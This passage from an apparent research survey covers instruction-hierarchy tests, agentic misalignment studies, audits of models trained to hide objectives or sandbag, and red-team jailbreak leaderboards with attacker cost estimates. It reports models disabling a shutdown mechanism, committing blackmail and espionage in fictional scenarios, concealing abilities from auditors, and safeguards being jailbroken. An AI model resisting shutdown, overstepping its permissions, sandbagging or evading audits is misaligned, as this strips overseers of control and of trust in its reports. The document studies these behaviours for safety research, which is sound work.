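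The training made the model too suspicious of two sets of harmless requests that resembled attacks, although in most tests it followed harmless user instructions nearly as often as before. It also learned to ignore every instruction it found while browsing, which would be a problem for a user who wants an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instructions on five levels, where earlier published methods used at most three or four, and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

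### System prompt against user

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the system prompt over the user when the two conflict, using simple requirements that a program could check. The system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. Other pairs conflicted over language, capital letters, word count or the use of particular words. The 1,200 prompts combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of requirements, each used in both directions. A response counted as obedient only if it fully met the system prompt's requirement.

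The first column below shows how often each model met a single requirement when nothing contradicted it. The other columns show how often it followed the system prompt's requirement in a conflict. "Emphasis" means that the system prompt included an instruction to always follow the requirement. The prompts for the last two columns add labels, such as "Constraint 1", and a sentence specifying which requirement takes priority.

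| Model | No conflict | Conflict | With emphasis | Labels, ranking in system prompt | Labels, ranking in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 38.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 37.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 75.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 70.5% | 80.7% |
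| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 75.1% |

A model that always met one of the two requirements, regardless of its source, would score 50%, because each requirement was in the system prompt half the time. In the table, only GPT-4o with emphasis scored above 50% without labels. A score near 10% means that the model usually met the user's requirement or neither one.

The results with labels show that most of these models could rank two instructions when the prompt spelled out the ranking, but didn't by default treat the system prompt as the higher authority. For all six models, the ranking sentence worked better in the user's message than in the system prompt, by about 15 points for the two smallest. An instruction hierarchy should produce the opposite result. Labels are also of limited use to an operator, who can't label a conflict before knowing what the user will ask for.

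In many of the conflicts, the models followed the requirement they already preferred. When Geng and colleagues put both conflicting requirements in the user's message without ranking them, all six models favoured lowercase over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. Similarly, in Rana's experiment with forbidden words, a ban was weakest where the model was already inclined to use the word.

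Models rarely pointed out the contradiction. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of cases. When GPT-4o pointed it out, it then met the user's requirement only 0.7% of the time, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's hierarchy training. But in 51.4% of these cases, it met neither the user's requirement nor the system prompt's.

Some of this disobedience may be harmless. A person who asks for fewer than five sentences would probably be annoyed to get ten, and an operator who set a usual length might not mind an exception. The test counts this as a failure because OpenAI's rules at the time said that developers' instructions should take priority in these conflicts. All six models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

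Mu and colleagues used conflicts closer to those in real products. In one case, the system prompt restricted a chatbot to sales emails, and the user requested an email asking Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a subscription. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email, but GPT-4o replied that it could only help with sales. The researchers wrote 239 messages for 14 system prompts based on real ones, and only some of the messages conflicted with the prompts. They also used attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to override each other's instructions.

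| Model | Everyday messages | Unrelated examples | Tensor Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% | 85.6% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 61.9% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra training | 66.9% | 81.0% | 78.5% |

GPT-4o and o3-mini did about equally well against deliberate attacks, but o3-mini was 18 points ahead on everyday messages and 27 points ahead when the conversation was full of unrelated examples. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model find the relevant instruction in a long text but is less helpful for resolving a conflict. Good results against attackers therefore don't show that a model will follow the operator's system prompt with ordinary customers.

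The extra training used pairs of responses to the same message, a good one from GPT-4o and a worse one from a weaker model. It lifted Llama above GPT-4o mini on all five of the researchers' main tests. They could also strengthen a system prompt without any training, by calculating each token's score twice, once with the system prompt (s₁) and once without it (s₀), and exaggerating the difference:

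adjusted score = s₀ + λ(s₁ − s₀)

λ multiplies the instruction's effect on a word's score, so λ = 1 gives the ordinary model. If a ban on goblins lowers the score of "goblin" from 4 to 3, then λ = 2 lowers it to 2. On the original Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised the test score with unrelated examples from 61.9% to 78.8%, but it added little after the extra training.

### Prohibitions that stand in the way of a goal

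An agent can also break a rule when no user has asked it to, because the rule makes its task harder. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) had models from several developers act as agents in a fictional company and put obstacles in the way of their goals. In passages that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, Anthropic reported that models from every major provider it tested were at least sometimes willing to do serious harm, such as blackmail or corporate espionage. Explicit instructions not to do these things made them less common but did not stop them. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

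Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, got a similar result in 2025 with a less dramatic test. Models worked through simple problems until they learned that their computer was about to shut down, and some disabled the shutdown mechanism to keep working. An instruction to allow the shutdown made this less common but did not stop it in every model. The instruction worked less well in the system prompt than in the user's message, as with Geng and colleagues' ranking sentence.

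Critics found such scenarios contrived or ambiguous. A fictional company in which blackmail is the obvious way out may prompt a model to continue the story as a thriller. A model told both to finish its problems and to allow a shutdown may have no clear ranking between the two instructions. If it keeps working, the cause could be a misunderstanding rather than a wish to survive. These objections weaken the experiments as evidence about what models want. They matter less to an operator, who needs the model to obey the prohibition however it interprets the situation, and whose own instructions may be just as ambiguous.

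OpenAI has since addressed part of this problem in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. But this rule is also a written instruction, so it needs the same kind of testing.

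### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, but a team can behave worse than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions could fix this in five Claude models. In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

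No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal, at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 patients home cost $500 each, which brought the average cost to $1,445 per patient even if the program treated no one unnecessarily. The researchers used a single agent's choice as their standard and measured safety as the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

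Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less with the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other.

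Srinivasan and colleagues then tried changes to the team. A group chat somewhat helped the two most capable models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Having team members review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Results were better when the manager made one programmer responsible for safety, with permission to change anyone's code. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work.

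The table shows the average gain of each arrangement over the ordinary team on the sepsis task. The last column is the share of that gain a statistical model attributes to three behaviours: testing the finished program, noticing harm to patients and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
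| Team with group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |

In the ordinary team, each programmer tended to stick to an assigned part of the program, even after noticing a problem elsewhere. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. A safety lead reduces it because checking the whole system becomes part of one agent's assignment. With a general appeal to all eight programmers, the agents had to overcome their habit of staying within their assignments.

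The specification, by contrast, hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. The researchers infer that it made each programmer's own decisions more cautious. Other researchers have also found that wording can shift a judgment in a particular direction. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models the same material with differently framed instructions and found measurable changes in their conclusions and in the evidence they selected.

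The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good but not conclusive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded the three behaviours from the transcripts knowing each run's final result, which could have influenced its verdicts even though it had to support them with quotations. The behaviours also explained the gap less well on the news task. The evidence for the remedies is stronger. The combination brought teams to within a few points of a single agent on the news task with every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained eight points behind. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an Opus 4.1 team with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. These results don't show how models from other developers would respond.

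A higher safety score doesn't always mean a better outcome. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but at four times the permitted cost. The instructions moved teams back towards the balance a single agent strikes, and an operator who wants a different balance would have to ask for it.

### Judgment where instructions run out

The sepsis team's instructions covered both safety and cost but didn't specify which to sacrifice. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that because models are taking more consequential actions, they must judge well in situations their instructions don't cover, without departing from what people intend or escaping human oversight.

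In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated. It also warns against a model using its judgment to decide privately what someone really wants, because that takes the decision away from that person. OpenAI says the model should instead raise considerations the user may have missed and then leave the choice to the user. For instance, the model might ask whether the user will regret sending an angry email, but predicting regret doesn't entitle it to withhold the email.

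Mowshowitz writes that the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged. Only the Spec can set rules at the highest level, and neither operators nor users can override them. Users can explicitly cancel some lower-level principles, and even an implied wish is enough to override the weakest defaults. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

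Publishing the rules doesn't ensure that models follow them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods to teach the values. To measure adherence, OpenAI samples a model's response to a test conversation and has another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade it under instructions that include the Spec. OpenAI checked its scoring guides against human labels on responses written for the purpose. Such checks become more important as the rules become more general, because a judge must decide whether a response was faithful to someone's intent, whereas a text search is enough to find a word like "goblin".

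System prompts are well suited to setting a chatbot's tone, subject and usual format, because an operator can rewrite one in minutes and see the effect at once, and an occasional lapse does little damage. Lapses are much less acceptable when the prompt sets a serious prohibition, and under the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a determined attacker can overcome any fixed wording. Training makes lapses less frequent and guides the model in situations that no instruction covers, but it doesn't guarantee compliance either. For an action that must never happen, such as deleting a customer's records, the operator can deny the agent permission to delete anything, which works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

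## Audits of planted secrets: can prompting reveal hidden behaviour?

An auditor looking for hidden behaviour doesn't know what to look for or whether there is anything to find, unlike an operator testing a system prompt, who knows what the model is supposed to do. If a thousand prompts turn up nothing, the model may be harmless or the prompts may have been the wrong ones. Researchers therefore train model organisms, which are models with a hidden behaviour that the researchers chose. They can give these models to an auditor who doesn't know the secret and count how often each method finds it.

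### Abilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Demonstrations written by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability. That could be a problem for auditors if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of anyone who could demonstrate the task.

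These experiments provide little evidence about prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the models resist jailbreaks, and they consider the models a poor fit for testing prompting methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that just writing the opening of a password-locked model's answer partly recovered the model's ability.

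### Secrets that a model denies knowing

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed a coded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal it. A third gave advice suited to a woman or to a man while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret.

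The most effective prompting methods gave the model the start of a text to continue. Some used the model's own answer, and others used the user's next message, on the theory that the model had learned to keep the secret only in its own replies. With these methods, the auditor identified the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. But the auditor had five guesses at the instruction and would have guessed the gender correctly half the time by chance.

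Reading the model's activations also helped with these two secrets, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of it. For the secret word, nearly every method failed on direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues think their training had suppressed that word very strongly. Variants of the same prompting methods did better.

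An objective is harder to guess than a word. In 2025, Marks and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective. Marks and colleagues introduced the method of having a model write the user's next message, but their study also used the model's internals. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting features in the activations. Because the study involved only one model and four teams, it shows that an audit can succeed but not how often audits are likely to.

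### A game with innocent models

If every model in a test has a secret, the test can't measure how often a method wrongly flags a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models without a secret. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for example to seem less dangerous in a safety test. One team at the UK government's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. The team gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

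The auditing team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
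| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly without training and two with it. They probably exaggerated their probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an innocent model. But after the first phase they wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

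Prompting caused much of the trouble because ordinary prompt sensitivity looked like sandbagging. The auditors ran the tests under many prompts, including Bible verses, and expected only a sandbagger to improve when the prompt gave no real help. But innocent models often improved as much or more, and different ones responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than Yew, a small model with extra layers that only made it look larger.

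The activations contained better evidence. A classifier trained to detect deception gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But it also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

In the second phase, the auditors trained models on a single correct answer from a test. Cedar's scores rose so sharply that the auditors changed their minds about it. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but later analysis found that the training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also gained 10 points on a set of science questions. Training therefore worked well for restoring hidden abilities but was less reliable as proof that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use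 it to remove possible sandbagging whether or not they can detect any.

### Automated auditors

A program can audit the same model repeatedly because it can start each audit without knowing the model's secret, which a person who has learned it can't do. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if one was correct.

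With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. When the agent had to write such openings itself, it did no better than with chat, and it never used this tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent's skill at prompting was therefore a large part of what the benchmark measured.

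Some tools made the agent worse. Giving it transcripts from the first version of Petri, another automated auditor, lowered its success rate to 30.9%. The transcripts helped it identify models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60, as it asked fewer questions of its own and followed ideas from the transcripts.

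How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then on examples of responses that kept the secret, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then with a method that also penalised admissions. On the harder group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, whether it used prompts or the model's internals. On the easier group, the tool that wrote varied openings reached 86.6%.

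A low detection rate can also mean that the planting failed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3 14B model. Only seven passed. The main AuditBench results come from Llama models, so this check doesn't show how many of the Llama models had the same problem.

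In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether examining a model's internals reveals anything that prompting can't. They trained 720 small models to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An auditor saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others.

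When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were false or absent, the best internal methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several popular ones had no reliable benefit. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which case applies. If an internal method succeeds on a model that would have given a true explanation if asked, that is weak evidence that the method will work on models that wouldn't.

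### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and uses a method that would catch it half the time. Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the behaviour and the audit would catch ten of them. That leaves 90 models with a clean result, of which ten have the behaviour, or about 11%. In general, if π is the probability before the audit and s is the chance of catching the behaviour when it is there,

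probability after finding nothing = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

The AuditBench rates show how much the answer depends on s.

| Chance of catching the behaviour | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 22.2% (average on the harder group) | 16% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 86.6% (best tool on the easier group) | 3% |

An auditor who finds nothing therefore can't say how reassuring that is without knowing which kind of model organism the real model resembles. The 20% is also a judgement, and testing model organisms can't improve it, because the researchers chose how many of the organisms would have a secret.

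Repeating the audit may not help much, and a different kind of method would add more. If each audit had an independent 50% chance of success, a second clean result would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 11% to 6%. But if the method catches the same half of behaviours every time, the second audit would miss whatever the first one missed, and the probability would stay at 11%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because some behaviours in AuditBench came up in ordinary conversation while others almost never did.

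The formula assumes that the audit never accuses an innocent model. If it accused 10% of them, a clean result would leave a 12% probability of hidden behaviour instead of 11%, but only about 56% of the accused models would have the behaviour, instead of all of them. AuditBench can't measure this false-alarm rate because all of its models have a hidden behaviour. In the sandbagging game, auditors using prompting and transcripts accused all three innocent models, so their accusations were very little evidence of sandbagging.

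### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Researchers usually add them through brief training on one subject, which can leave clear traces in the activations. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues planted behaviours in two of their three kinds of model without mixing unrelated conversations into the training, and the internal methods looked unrealistically good. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

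Szablewski and colleagues tested this objection. They gave models with about a billion parameters harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used several training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One method of describing activations in words revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in models they had trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's responses. The rate was 10.8% when they mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how an accidental habit would arise.

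Most of the models showed their quirk only when its subject came up, so an investigator who read only their responses to unrelated prompts found almost nothing.

But planting a secret can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting often damages a model in other ways. Some of the Pando models had learned to answer with a single word, so they gave no explanation when asked for one, and auditors did worse as a result. When Wang and colleagues retrained such models with less damage, one internal method tended to improve most in the models whose general ability had recovered most. Realistic training and undamaged models are both desirable, but they can have opposite effects on an auditor's success.

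A planted secret may also be more deliberately hidden than one that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues designed Cedar to fool auditors by imitating the mistakes of a real, weaker model. In an easier trial game, with models trained on deliberately poor answers, the auditors identified one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and wrongly flagged none. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the audit and be harder to detect than Cedar.

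One way to settle such questions is to study concealment that researchers didn't plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used Chinese open models whose developers had trained them to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or misstate facts about them. The models sometimes answered truthfully, so they had the knowledge. The researchers asked each of 90 questions ten times and counted how many known facts the answers contained.

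One small Qwen3 model gave 26% of the facts when asked ordinary questions, and 73% after training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Prompting also helped, especially filling the conversation with earlier questions and answers or removing the usual chat formatting. Both methods worked on three much larger models too. But having the model write the user's next message, which had been very effective on two of the planted secrets, made the answers less honest than ordinary questions did.

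This is good evidence that a method's success on planted secrets may not carry over, even to other hidden knowledge. It is weaker evidence about unintended secrets, because the developers censored the models deliberately. Casademunt and colleagues also favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, which affects how well each method appears to work.

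### Prompts that create what they look for

An audit can also appear to find a hidden behaviour that the model doesn't have. For example, an auditor who suspects that a bakery's chatbot secretly favours one brand of flour might ask it to play a chatbot paid by the brand's maker. Almost any model would praise the flour in that role, whether or not it had a hidden preference for it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this danger to the research of the 1960s and 1970s that tried to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and discovered that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, until observers realised that he was getting the answer from his trainer's breathing.

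Some experiments on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, give the model much stronger cues. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable their oversight. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity). They ask for proper control conditions before anyone claims that models are inclined to scheme, though they don't dismiss the risk.

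This distinction helps decide when a leading prompt is acceptable. Pressing a model to solve a hard problem doesn't give it the ability to do so, provided the prompt doesn't contain the solution. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example that a prompt containing a French dictionary would not be a fair test of whether a model can translate from French. The honesty training that Casademunt and colleagues used contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. A prompt can, however, give a model a tendency, as the flour example shows.

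Confessions have the same weakness. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make models more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. When asked whether its last answer had been inaccurate, one of the censored models answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Auditors should check confessions against the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

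Leading prompts are still appropriate for testing safeguards, because real attackers will use them, and dangerous instructions are dangerous whether or not the model would have offered them unprompted. But a claim about what a model does by default requires neutral prompts and a count of how often the behaviour appears, or a forecast if it is too rare to count.

It also needs a comparison with a model that lacks the behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues also ran their internal methods on the original models. There, the methods didn't help the auditor find the secret word or the user's gender, but they helped a little with the coded instruction because the original model could already decode some of it. Auditors of commercial models rarely have a clean copy to compare against. They can use an earlier version or another developer's model, but that comparison may mislead them. In the sandbagging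 audit, the comparison with a trusted reference model misled the auditors because models that weren't sandbagging reacted so differently to the same prompts.

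## Red-team trials of deployed systems

Red-teamers try to get past a developer's safeguards, whereas auditors look for behaviour the developer may not know about. Many red-teamers attack the service that customers use, which may screen each prompt, monitor the model's reasoning, check the answer before the user receives it and suspend accounts that send suspicious requests.

Testing the model alone can't show how well these layers work together. Suppose a service has three layers, each of which lets through 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if any disguise that gets past one layer also gets past the others, the figure is one in ten.

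A red-team trial limits the attacker's money, time or attempts. When red-teamers find no jailbreak, they have shown only that they couldn't find one within those limits using the methods they tried.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, launched a leaderboard that compares the safeguards of leading commercial models. Timm and colleagues sent their attacks through the developers' APIs. They combined 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

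The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with little legitimate use, and the other half stated a harmful aim more openly. Running every candidate jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least four went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on half of these went on to all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 of the 72. The first screen probably discarded few good candidates, since a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would pass it about 97% of the time.

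| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expert guidance raised the share of universal candidates from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The red-teamer did not tailor the candidates to any model. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains, the success rates of random and expert-guided candidates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random candidates, but more effectively. For the other two models, the expert's skill in choosing among these techniques did not change the number of universal candidates.

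Timm and colleagues believe that a technique's underlying mechanism transfers, rather than its published wording. Some techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini across the domains, while others helped only in some cases. But the team reports no comparison between its rebuilt versions and the original wordings, so its belief about transfer is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result.

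### How the judge's errors affect the count

A response counted as a success only if three automated scorers, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, judged it one. The first rated how fully the response complied, the second whether it addressed the request, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Members of the red team then labelled 600 responses by hand. Measured against those labels, the scorers passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes.

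The judge's misses can keep a strong jailbreak below the 75% bar. If the judge made errors at these rates on every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to average 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even a perfect jailbreak would average only 67%. Ten jailbreaks did clear the bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the judge is probably better at recognising the complete answers that a strong jailbreak produces. Still, the counts of jailbreaks that cleared the bar are likely to be too low, especially in biology.

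Judge error is a less likely explanation for the zero results for Claude and GPT. The hand-labelled sample included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies, and people found no successes among them after a second review. None of the labellers was a weapons expert, and nobody tested whether the weaker models' instructions would work.

### What the filters blocked

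Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. The service often rejected the request before the model generated anything. The table gives the share of requests without a jailbreak that were blocked this way, averaged over the technical and the more openly harmful ones.

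| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four services blocked most plain requests and random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok or Gemini. This suggests that early blocking also helps against jailbreaks, although the judge's errors in biology may explain part of the pattern.

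Defences other than early blocking can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol's service let nearly all the plain chemical requests through to the model, yet none of the 1,500 candidate attacks was universal in that domain, so trained refusals or later checks must have stopped enough of them.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The $58 for Grok is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies a total of about $3,700. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop there. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly

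cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

with an adjustment that raises the cost when the successful candidates are minor variants of each other. They assume that the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. Outside biology, this attacker would spend between $102 and $206 per domain on Grok, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini. An attacker who skipped the quick screen would spend $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

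The dollar figures therefore depend heavily on how the attacker works, though the order of the models stayed the same in every variation the researchers tried. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok in the cyber domain at $24, compared with $206 under the second method. The announcement also describes a $58 attack that worked on Grok in every domain, but according to the technical report, the researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

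For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers estimated a floor of about $14,200. If n random candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that the share of universal jailbreaks among all possible candidates is below about

3/n

which is 0.3% for 1,000 candidates. The floor is the expected cost of a search if the true share were right at this limit. Testing twice as many candidates without success would therefore roughly double the floor, even though the model hadn't changed. Grok 4.5 has the same floor in biology as Claude does. The floor also can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break, because both have the same one.

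All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. They are most useful for comparing models under the same attack. A developer can't use them to work out what a determined criminal would have to spend.

### Why the UK institute finds jailbreaks that FAR.AI doesn't

By contrast, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given.

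Some systems now take longer to jailbreak. AISI attacked the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, with biological requests. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

If both models had been equally hard to break, with the same chance of success in every minute, luck alone would have made the second search at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one in 43 such comparisons. However, AISI chose this pair to illustrate progress, and it found much less progress elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported that one model took about five hours to break on biological requests and ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from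 about 30 minutes to five hours to break.

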